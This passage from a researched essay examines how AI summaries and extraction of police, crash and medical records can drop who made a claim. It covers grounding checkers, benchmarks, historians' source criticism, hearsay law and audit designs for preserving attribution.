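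A later reader needs to know which statements came from the recording, which the officer added from memory, and which the model introduced. Comparing the first draft with the signed report would help separate them. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep the first draft.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose when a report was written partly or wholly with AI and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm the facts, and the agency must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, with a log of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires a disclosure of AI use and a statement that the officer has checked the report, but the disclosure doesn't show which parts AI wrote.

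Officers can also write reports with ordinary chatbots. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force. She noted body-camera video of an agent giving ChatGPT a short sentence about an encounter and several images, then asking it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that, to the extent that agents produced reports this way, it further undermined their credibility and might explain why the reports didn't match the video. She had seen only one agent do this, so her remark doesn't show how common it was. But the case is more troubling than a draft based on a transcript, because a model given so little has to make up most of the detail. An extraction system that later processes the report can't distinguish those details from what the agent saw.

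### Summaries of hospital records

Hospitals use language models to condense long charts. Williams and colleagues (2025) took 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, and had a model write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the patient's notes. Twenty-two doctors rated these summaries and those written by the hospital's doctors, without knowing which were which. They rated the two similarly for overall quality. The model's summaries were more concise but contained more errors, about 2.9 each compared with 1.8.

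The study checked each summary against the patient's notes and counted anything left out, wrong or made up as an error. A summary that repeated a false entry in the notes, such as the "denies nausea" that the Australian ward recordings exposed, would therefore count as accurate.

Researchers could use recordings like those to test whether AI summaries are true. A model would summarise the interns' notes, and reviewers would compare each summary with both the notes and the footage. They could then count the mistakes the model introduced separately from those it carried over from the notes.

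## Why checking an output against its source misses the problem

The doctors who counted errors in the San Francisco discharge summaries compared each summary with the patient's notes. Developers now use software to make the same comparison, called a grounding check, because models write far more than people can check. It can show that a model invented something, but not that the record is wrong. A lenient check will also pass an output that presents a driver's account as fact.

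### How a grounding check works

A model first splits the output into separate claims, since a sentence may be half right. "The driver was going 30 mph and the pedestrian ran into the road" becomes two claims. The program then finds the relevant source passage for each claim, and a model or a person judges whether the passage supports it. The score is usually the share of claims that the source supports, so an output with nine of ten claims supported scores 90%.

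Developers set different rules for judging claims. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the judge can mark a passage as supporting all of a claim or only part of it, and one contradicted detail refutes the whole claim. In *Nomad* (2026), which scores AI-written research reports, the judge receives only the claim and the text of a cited source. If a claim has several citations, the most favorable verdict counts.

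Attribution can disappear while a model splits the text into claims, before any claim is judged. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) tells the splitting model to keep reporting verbs such as "said". But the automatic checks that follow look for compound claims, repetition, and missing names, dates and numbers. They would not catch the loss of "driver stated", because "driver" is not a name, date or number. The prompt in *VERISCORE* (2024) keeps the speaker's name on a quotation but excludes opinions and personal experiences, so a program that follows it might leave a witness's account out of the score.

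### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, showed why researchers need both terms. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries. Some of it garbled information from the article, but more of it came from outside. Over 90% of the outside additions were wrong, but some were factual without being faithful. For example, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year.

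With institutional records, the more important case is an output that is faithful to its source but false. If a crash narrative gives a car's speed as 30 mph but a camera across the street recorded it at 42 mph, the output "speed = 30" matches the narrative and is still wrong.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a formal standard for faithfulness called Attributable to Identified Sources. A sentence *s* meets the standard if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, *s*", where P is the source. The researchers deliberately avoid judging whether *s* is true. They treat source quality as a separate question and assume that a real system may choose its sources for their trustworthiness.

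Many listeners would probably accept the sentence "According to the police report, the pedestrian ran into the road." A careful listener would object that the claim came from the driver. Even if the sentence should pass, the words "according to the police report" appear only in the test, so people who use the database never see them.

The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) defines attribution metrics as ones that don't assess factual correctness. But *Wyvern* (2026) notes that the field uses "factuality" to mean either support by a cited source or agreement with outside answers. A buyer who hears that a system is "95% factual" could easily assume the wrong meaning.

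### What current checkers score

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding is a well-known test of whether models stick to a document. Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), according to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). Judge models first disqualify responses that don't fulfil the request, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. They then decide whether the document fully supports each remaining response. The test had 1,719 examples at launch, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

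A second version of the benchmark kept the same prompts and updated the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the prompt writers were instructed to avoid analysis of tone or the author's intent. That makes the scoring cleaner but leaves untested much of the skill a reader needs to notice a slanted record.

Other benchmarks test the checkers. LLM-AggreFact has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, and people have labelled whether a document supports each one. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, on which random guessing would score 50%. It is the average of how often a checker accepts supported claims and how often it rejects unsupported ones.

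*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combines three commercial models into a checker that scores 79.5%, level with the best single model on the leaderboard in November 2026. Jev, the model Rafe and Das used to find pregnancies in Texas narratives, scores 78.7%. Hobbs and Hinson sell their checker, but they released its answers so that others can verify the score. On average, the checker accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. On long news articles, where it has the best score on the leaderboard, it catches only 33 of 57 unsupported claims.

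Checkers can therefore still improve a lot at their own task. But even a checker with a perfect score would only match people's judgments about what each document supports. Scoring a model against official crash codes, as the Arkansas benchmark did, has a similar limit.

### Three sentences about one pedestrian

In the invented crash narrative, the driver said that the pedestrian "ran out from between parked cars", the officer could not interview her, and no witnesses were found. A summary might describe her movements in three ways.

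Two real sets of instructions show how much the verdict depends on the judge. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is strict. The source must directly support or trivially entail every factual claim, and in case of doubt the judge must reject the sentence. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) is more lenient, because it also accepts reasonable inferences and has the judge ignore hedges. These are the likely verdicts if a person applies each prompt as written, though a model might decide differently:

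| Summary sentence | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt | If she ran | If she walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pedestrian ran into the road" | Reject | Accept | True | False |
| "The driver said the pedestrian ran into the road" | Accept | Accept | True | True |
| "It is not established how the pedestrian entered the road" | Probably reject | Not scored | True | True |

A strict judge should reject "The pedestrian ran into the road" because the narrative contains only the driver's statement, which could be false. A lenient judge can reasonably infer that she ran, since nothing in the narrative contradicts him. The prompt that *FaithLens* (2025) uses for its comparison models allows similar inferences, since a statement need only be "strongly implied" by the document.

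The cautious sentence scores worst, although it may be the most useful one for a claims adjuster. The narrative contains no statement that the matter is unsettled. A reader has to infer this from the missing interview and the lack of witnesses, so a strict judge may well reject the sentence as doubtful. The instruction in the lenient prompt is to skip claims about what is absent unless the source contradicts them. A developer who tuned a summariser to raise either score would have little reason to keep the sentence.

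The last two columns differ only for "The pedestrian ran into the road". The narrative and the summary are the same whether she ran or walked, so a checker that reads only those two texts cannot determine which column applies, even if it uses a more capable model.

The example involves three separate failures. Dropping "the driver said" is lost attribution, which a better checker can catch because the missing words are in the narrative. If the driver was wrong, the source is false, and only evidence from outside the narrative can reveal that. Failing to mention the missing interview is an omission, and a score based on the summary's claims doesn't reflect it.

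### Do checkers notice lost attribution?

No published test appears to measure how grounding checkers handle reported speech, hedges or disputed claims in police reports, crash reports or clinical notes. The closest evidence comes from meetings, interviews and the stored memories of AI assistants.

For *TofuEval* (2024), Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues had professional linguists examine 1,479 AI summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. One of their error types was "Stating Opinion As Fact", as when a summary stated that airlines had "forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was one speaker's opinion. The language models they tested for detecting errors missed more of every type than older, specialised programs did, but the language models date from 2023.

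Both TofuEval datasets are now part of LLM-AggreFact, so current checkers are tested on some errors of this kind. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 58% of the unsupported claims in the interview summaries and 73% in the council summaries. Those figures combine all types of error, so its rate of catching opinions stated as fact could be higher or lower.

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) tested lost attribution more directly. AI assistants often condense conversations into short notes for later use, and "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" can become a note that Alice was promoted. Kwon asked two models whether such notes would mislead a later reader. Of 20 notes that he had judged misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. A model would explain its verdict by saying that the note captured the "core fact", overlooking that the note had dropped the claim's source.

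Haiku did much better on examples that Kwon had phrased unusually to defeat a word list, catching 92% of 26 bad notes. Kwon's own program, which relies mainly on lists of words such as "reportedly", caught 58% of the bad notes in these examples, down from 95% in the realistic set.

These numbers are small, and Kwon judged the notes himself. He also reports that only 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim. If these were the same 20 notes, as seems likely, some of the 14 misses were errors of other kinds.

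Experiments on hearsay fit this picture. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene and a new piece of information, then measured how far the information changed their estimate of whether another statement was true. The estimates moved by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Introducing the information with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by only 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 model configurations and had no clear effect in the other two. The experiment had no human comparison, so the right reduction is unknown. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) found that ten models' ability to confirm what a user believed varied widely with the verb used. The verbs tested included "was told" and "read online".

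Part of the remedy is to have the judge check whether a summary preserves the source's certainty and attributions. One checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) allowed a summary to state hedged claims moderately more strongly than the source did. Because that wording had let hedged claims be presented as facts, a revised version added checks on certainty, on who said a quoted statement, and on misleading omissions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has judges ask whether a summary drops words such as "may" and whether it keeps claims attributed to particular people or studies. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) measures how often a model's hospital handoff summary keeps a diagnosis at its original level of certainty.

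The format of the source also affects whether doubt survives. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), models compressed notes that gave a claim's source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets. One model kept the doubt in 30% of notes with labelled fields and 14% with brackets, and another kept it in 56% and 41%. Even with labelled fields, the doubt was often lost, so developers who use them would still need to check the output.

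### What the score leaves out

Suppose a summary contains three claims from the crash narrative: the driver said he was going about 30 mph, the driver said the pedestrian ran out, and nobody interviewed the pedestrian. The narrative supports all three, so the summary scores 3 out of 3. If a developer deletes the claim about the interview, the summary scores 2 out of 2, which is still 100%, even though readers have lost the best reason to doubt the driver.

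To detect this, a checker has to start from the source. It can list the facts there and count how many reach the output, which gives the shorter summary 2 out of 3. Tang and colleagues similarly scored completeness separately from consistency. But a simple count gives the pedestrian's dark clothing as much weight as the missing interview. The faithfulness rubric in *HumaniBench* (2025) penalises omissions only if they create a false impression. That is closer to what a claims adjuster needs, though the judge must first recognise why the interview matters.

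Extracting records into fields makes omissions harder to score. If the designer never created a field for "pedestrian interviewed", the database counts as complete without recording whether the pedestrian was interviewed.

### One driver, three documents

When a claim is in doubt, developers often add citations, a second model or more passages to support it. These help show that the claim is in the documents, but they add little evidence that it is true if every document depends on the same person.

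Suppose a driver is three times as likely to say that a pedestrian ran if she did run than if she walked. Starting from even odds, his statement raises the odds that she ran to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three equally reliable, independent witnesses who all said she ran would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. But a crash report, a claim file and a lawyer's letter that all repeat the driver leave the odds at 3 to 1, because once he has made his statement, the claim file and the letter would contain it whether or not she ran.

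An output could accurately cite all three documents. *Nomad*'s scoring requires only one supporting citation, so the other two wouldn't change the score, but a human reader who sees all three may well give the claim more credit.

Repetition can influence models too. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with documents that contradicted each other. The models preferred information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. A new method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The preference for institutions could also lead a model to trust a private driver's claim because it appears in an official police file, but Schuster used invented sources.

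Agreement between models has the same weakness. When two of the models in Hobbs and Hinson's system were both confident that a document supported a claim, they were right about 98.7% of 5,911 claims. Their agreement is strong evidence of what the document supports, but it can't corroborate the driver's statement because both models read the same document.

Hobbs and Hinson's scoring rule rightly counts evidence with a shared origin only once. LLM-AggreFact supplies one text for each claim, so their results don't show how well the rule works across several documents. The program also needs the origin of each account, which copied text often doesn't show.

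### The case for these checks

Developers built grounding checks to catch invented content, which models still produce. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the AI company Vectara, which tests how often models add unsupported content when they summarise documents. The rates for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

In some kinds of text, invention is a far larger problem than lost qualifications. Kwon examined notes that a model had extracted from business emails and judged 29 of them bad. In 27, the model had made a claim up, inferred it or got it wrong, and only 2 had lost a qualification. One note stated that two people worked together in logistics, although the sender of the email had only asked them whether the logistics team could build a report. Kwon also points out that a news summary can drop "according to the AP" and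 still serve its purpose. Nobody has made the same count for police or medical records, so the proportions there could be quite different.

Even an imperfect check removes many errors. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 claims from a set of reports and the reports don't support 100 of them. At the average rates of Hobbs and Hinson's system, the check would catch 77 of the 100 and wrongly flag 163 of the other 900. Among the 760 claims that pass, the unsupported share would fall from 10% to 3%. Staff would review 240 flagged claims, about two-thirds of which the reports do support, but that is much less work than reviewing all 1,000.

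Some researchers also score models on fidelity to the source, even when the source is false, and they have good reason. If models were free to replace whatever they doubted, readers could no longer tell the officer's errors from the model's. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses documents that may contain false claims, and its rubric counts a summary as faithful only if it repeats those claims at full strength. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), the supplied text takes precedence if it conflicts with the outside world. A summary that repeats the false advice in a discharge note does well by these standards.

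An error with a known source is also easier to correct. Both *Nomad*'s judge and Hobbs and Hinson's system return the passage behind each verdict, and an agency could store that passage next to the field. An adjuster who doubted "speed = 30" could then read it and see the words "Driver stated". If footage later showed the car going 42 mph, the agency could find every other entry that came from the same driver's account, including the one about the pedestrian running.

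## Source criticism applied to extraction

A link from "speed = 30" back to the words "Driver stated" helps only if the reader knows how to judge those words. Historians, intelligence officers and judges have long had to decide how much weight to give statements they can't verify. Historians use a method called source criticism. Before using a document as evidence, they ask who made it, why, how that person knew what it reports, and whether other sources corroborate it.

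### What historians ask of a document

Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos, two French historians, set out the classic version of source criticism in an 1898 handbook. External criticism comes first and covers who wrote the document, when and where, and which parts the author copied. Internal criticism covers what the author's statements meant, whether the author believed them, and whether the author was in a position to know.

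A copied passage is no better as evidence than its source. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, took some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages are not evidence about the ninth century. Historians detect copying mainly through shared mistakes, because two writers working independently are unlikely to make the same ones.

If three chroniclers describe an event and two of them copied the third, the historian has only one observation. Langlois and Seignobos held that agreement between two accounts proves nothing until a historian has shown that they are independent. They also distrusted very close agreement, because two people who watch the same event notice different things. Accounts that overlap in a few details are therefore better evidence than accounts that match throughout. A program that treats the closest match as the best confirmation reverses this ranking.

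Internal criticism judges each statement separately, because an honest and capable author can be right about one thing and wrong about the next. The historian looks for reasons the author might mislead, such as personal gain or loyalty to a group. Official procedure can be another reason, since someone who has to certify that a meeting followed the rules may do so even when it didn't. The author may also have made an honest mistake because they had a poor view, were too busy to pay attention, or wrote the account much later. Langlois and Seignobos particularly distrusted details that people supply to fill a blank on a form when the subject doesn't interest them. The unsupported ear examinations that Berdahl and colleagues found in emergency notes fit that description well.

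When an author only repeats what somebody else said, the historian has to assess the informant instead, and then the informant's informant. Often the original source can't be traced. A historian with only one account should write "Thucydides states" rather than assert the fact, and Rafe and Das followed the same rule by writing of "documented" pregnancies.

### A letter for the source, a number for the claim

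British naval intelligence developed a more compact method, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer gives the source a letter, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), and the information a number, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"). F and 6 mean that the officer can't judge. A doubtful report from a usually reliable source gets B4. Officers should choose the letter and the number separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

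In practice, raters tend to choose the letter for reliability and the number for accuracy together. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1 or C3. B2 alone made up about three-quarters. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course chose a different number from the instructors about half the time, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

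Samet then tested 37 army captains near the end of their intelligence training. Only ten treated the two scales as independent. The captains also disagreed about what the grades meant. For "fairly reliable", their estimates of the chance that a report was true ranged from 40% to 80%, and for "doubtfully true" from 15% to 65%. On average, they gave an A1 report a 96% chance of being true, an E1 report 75% and an A5 report 38%, so the number affected their estimates much more than the letter did.

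Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single estimate of the probability that a report is true. Such estimates would be easier to compare, but they would hide the reasons behind them, and an adjuster who later obtained a video wouldn't know what to revise. A database can avoid grades by storing facts on which two readers should agree, such as "driver of the car involved", instead of judgements such as "fairly reliable", which meant 40% to one captain and 80% to another.

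### Who had a duty to tell the officer

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. American courts exclude it by default, largely because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but they allow many exceptions. When a police report repeats a driver's words, the officer's writing is one layer of hearsay and the driver's statement is another. Lawyers call this hearsay within hearsay, and each layer needs its own exception.

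In *Johnson v. Lutz*, a leading New York case, a motorcyclist had died in a collision with a truck. The defendants offered a police officer's report under a 1928 statute that let courts accept routine business records without calling every clerk who had contributed. The officer hadn't seen the collision. He had written down what people at the scene told him, and they may have been repeating what others had told them. Judge Hubbs (1930) explained that the statute covered information from people with a duty to supply it, such as a shop's clerks. Bystanders have no such duty, so the trial judge had been right to exclude the report.

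Summaries in the New York Appellate Digest (2015) show that New York courts still separate what an officer saw from what an officer heard. In another case from the Digest, a crash diagram was inadmissible because the officer hadn't seen the crash and the source of the information in the drawing was unclear. An extraction system could easily treat a diagram as a measurement because it looks like one.

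Hospital records have the same problem. In *Geroeami v. Fancy Fruit Produce*, a hospital record mentioned the injured man's intoxication. The doctor testified that the man had not been intoxicated and that the remark came from "some bystander there", whom he couldn't identify. The appeal court held this part of the record inadmissible. A model filling in an alcohol field from that record would probably have returned "yes".

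People who are required to report an event may still have reason to slant their account. After a train hit a car at a Massachusetts crossing in 1940, a railway official interviewed the engineer, who died before the trial. The Second Circuit's appeal opinion, *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), describes the statement as a stenographic record of questions and answers, so the railway also influenced which subjects the engineer discussed. The railway argued that the statement was admissible because it took such statements routinely. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the statements' main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". If routine collection were enough, any company could make its own version of an accident admissible by regularly taking such statements.

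Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) exempts public records from the hearsay rule, including what officials observed under a duty to report. In criminal cases, however, the exception doesn't cover observations by law-enforcement personnel. Smith's *Hearsay Exceptions* describes a North Carolina rule with the same restriction. According to *Public Records*, a section of an evidence-law text, one federal appeals court also refused to let prosecutors use the business-records exception to admit such reports, although some courts have been more permissive. Courts have accepted routine, non-adversarial police records, such as a printout of license plates at a border crossing. In civil cases, the rule also covers findings from official investigations, but a private citizen's statement inside an official record still needs its own exception, according to course notes from Indiana University.

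Courts use these tests to exclude statements, but a database designer shouldn't use them that way, because a bystander with no duty to report may be the most neutral witness available. The jury in *Johnson v. Lutz* could also hear witnesses in person, so it lost little when the report was excluded, whereas a database user usually has no witnesses to question.

Excluding a report from trial also does little to limit its influence elsewhere. California generally bars crash reports from civil injury trials, but *Winning bicycle crash cases that have adverse traffic collision reports* (Stephenson, Smith and Allen, 2021) describes insurers using them to deny claims. One report blamed a cyclist for excessive speed on a road with a 35 mph limit. His lawyers calculated from the gears of his single-speed beach cruiser that even a short burst of fast pedalling would have taken him to only about 14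 mph, and the insurer agreed to negotiate. Stephenson and his co-authors represent cyclists and chose cases that turned out well for them, so their article can't be used to estimate how often reports are wrong.

### Recoding the crash

An extraction system could store seven things about each claim: who made it, how they knew, what stake they had, the exact wording, any dispute, any independent corroboration, and who was not heard. Applied to the invented crash narrative, that gives the following entries:

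| Entry | Car's speed | Pedestrian's movement | Pedestrian's clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "about 30 mph" | "ran out from between parked cars" | "in dark clothing" |
| Speaker | Driver, through the officer | Driver, through the officer | Unclear: driver or officer |
| Basis of knowledge | Not stated | Probably saw her | Saw her, at the crash or afterwards |
| Stake | Party to the crash | Party to the crash | Depends on the speaker |
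| Dispute | None recorded; pedestrian not interviewed | None recorded; pedestrian not interviewed | None recorded; pedestrian not interviewed |
| Independent corroboration | None in the report | None in the report | None in the report |
| Not heard | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

The system leaves a field empty if nobody in the narrative made the claim that would fill it, which keeps out "contributing factor = dark clothing." When the wording makes it unclear who is speaking, as with the clothing, the system records the speaker as unclear instead of guessing.

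The dispute entry needs at least three values (disputed, agreed and not asked), because a record may show no dispute either when the other party agreed or when nobody asked them. "No witnesses located" should also have its own entry, with the officer as the speaker, because the narrative doesn't show whether the officer knocked on every door in the street or just looked around.

The wording in a record may differ from what the speaker said. "Ran out" could be the officer's paraphrase of "suddenly she was there". In the Australian ward recordings, an intern reported that a patient had denied something, but the patient's own words contradicted this. The system should therefore mark whether the record contains a direct quotation or a summary.

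To handle copying, each claim can carry an identifier for the original observation, which serves the same purpose as the historian's family tree. If a claim file and a lawyer's letter repeat the driver's account, both get the driver's identifier, and a program counts them as one source. If a camera later shows the car going 42 mph, staff add that as a new claim with its own identifier and mark the two as conflicting. They keep the driver's statement unchanged, because what he said may itself matter to an investigator.

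The design also changes what a city can publish. To use invented figures, a city with a conventional database might report 400 crashes in which a pedestrian ran into the road. With the new one, it could report that drivers said this happened in 400 crashes, that outside evidence supported them in 60 and contradicted them in 25, and that there was no other evidence in the remaining 315. A safety engineer would probably use the second version more cautiously.

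### Models that recognise a good source and ignore it

Nobody appears to have tested this whole design on police, crash or medical records. The nearest experiments ask how models weigh sources that disagree.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which observers made conflicting claims. The scenarios included how often each observer's earlier reports had proved correct. In separate prompts, they asked which observer had the better record and which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the two observers' records, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the models' choices changed. In other versions, they varied whether the reports came from independent evidence.

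| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Shift when the records were swapped | Shift when independence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

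All six models could identify which source had been more reliable, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use this information. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record and hardly responded to whether sources were independent. The disputes had no single correct answer, so a larger shift isn't always better. But two agencies could store identical attribution and reach different conclusions because they used different models. Some models also responded to things that should be irrelevant. Changing the order of the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points.

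Instructions on weighing evidence helped some models. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a structured list of the evidence, then added a rule for weighing it. Compared with the list alone, the rule increased the two larger models' reliance on the sources' track records by 39.2 and 47.2 points, but the smallest model showed no comparable change. All three still answered correctly every time when a trusted record settled the dispute. For a database, this suggests that a model reading the seven entries also needs instructions on how to use them. But real police files seldom show how often a driver or witness has been right before.

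Models did worse when they had to rely on their own knowledge of a source's reputation. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular news outlet had given a different figure. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at moving their answers towards the truth but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Simple instructions, such as to rate the source before answering, improved some results. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

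Rating sources may also add very little. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a method for measuring how models handle contradictory documents, and the method treats all the documents as equally trustworthy. In a preliminary experiment, having a model start by judging the documents' trustworthiness raised its score on a test of truthful answers from 85.03 to 85.19.

To test the design directly, researchers would start with real crash narratives in which people had marked every speaker and every expression of doubt. Models would convert each narrative into ordinary fields and into claim records, and the researchers would measure how much attribution survived in each version. They would then give the two versions to different claims adjusters and compare the adjusters' decisions on fault with video of the crashes.

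### Auditing a random sample

Even perfect claim records would contain only what people said. To learn how often those statements were true, an agency would have to draw a random sample of its records each year and look for outside evidence. For crashes, that could be video, vehicle data or hospital diagnoses. For medical notes, it could be recordings made with the patient's consent, or the patient's own answer to "Did you say this?" Reviewers should examine the outside evidence before they read the record, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments retained false details from a police report even after watching the footage.

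A sample of records can't reveal events that nobody recorded. The agency would also need to sample events from another source, such as hospital patients or camera footage, and check how many had a record. The New York monitor's researchers found unreported stops by starting from video.

Suppose an agency samples 400 crashes in which only the driver gave an account and finds usable video of 120. If the video contradicts the driver in 12 of them, the error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%. Adjusters could use that estimate to judge roughly how cautious to be, but it is too imprecise for comparing neighborhoods. It also may not apply to the 280 crashes without video, many of which probably happened on darker roads with fewer cameras. The agency should publish the number of crashes without video along with the error rate.

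The audit would supply the error rates that the Rogan-Gladen correction needs, but it would be a poor way to grade individual officers. If auditors check five of an officer's reports and find one wrong, the officer's true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

### Cost, neglect and fairness

Storing seven entries for every claim in millions of narratives would be wasteful. Langlois and Seignobos accepted that some facts need less scrutiny because they are easy to observe and nobody has a reason to lie about them. The date of a crash is usually one of them. An agency could keep full claim records for speed, fault, intoxication, motive and whether a patient followed treatment, and use ordinary fields for the rest. A model has to read the narrative anyway, so the larger expense would probably be staff time for obtaining video, contacting patients and reviewing conflicts. The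 cost of that time is unknown.

Users may also ignore the extra entries. Once most army reports are rated B2, the grade does little to distinguish them, and "driver, through the officer" could become equally routine. Analysts also delete columns they don't need, so putting the source inside the value, as in "about 30 mph (driver's estimate)", would help preserve it when the data is moved to another spreadsheet. Anderson and colleagues found that readers trusted an officer's report less when they heard that it conflicted with video. This suggests that a visible conflict marker could work, but their readers weren't using a database.

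The model may also apply its own biases about who is credible, such as the preference for institutions that Schuster found. This makes a free-text entry for "stake" risky, because a model might write "wants opioids" for a patient with sickle cell disease and "none" for the doctor. Assigning the stake from a short list of roles, by the same rule for everyone, would be safer. An officer who describes his own use of force and the man he hit would then both be entered as "party to the event".

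Officers and clinicians might reasonably object that this treats honest people as suspects. Langlois and Seignobos thought excessive distrust was almost as harmful as credulity, and gave the example of Hardouin, a priest who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks. If drivers' accounts proved right in 90% of audited crashes, an insurer who ignored them all would reject nine true accounts for every false one. A person's stake in what a record says is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that they lied.

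The wording of the conflict entry matters for the same reason. For Connecticut's unmatched tickets, "no matching court record" would have been a fairer label than "falsified". Audits can also protect honest authors, since independent video that agrees with an officer's report supports it better than a supervisor's signature does.

### Why the hostile wording should stay in the file

Some hospitals may prefer to have software rewrite slanted notes in neutral language. Rewriting did little to restore the models' treatment choices in Huang and colleagues' experiment. It can also leave human readers worse off.

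Suppose a doctor who disbelieves a patient writes "Insists the pain is 9 out of 10" and skips part of the examination. Changing "insists" to "reports" hides the doctor's attitude, but the examination is still incomplete. Historians use signs of an author's sympathy or dislike to decide which of the author's other statements need checking, and the rewording removes that evidence.

Leaving the original note on the screen also has a drawback, because hostile wording led trainee doctors to choose weaker pain treatment. A compromise would be to show "Reports pain of 9 out of 10" first, keep the original sentence one click away, and add a label such as "The author expressed doubt and gave no reason". The label might prompt the next doctor to examine the patient again, or it might pass on the suspicion in more polite words. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the original note, the neutral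 version, or the neutral version with the label, and counting how many decide to repeat the examination.
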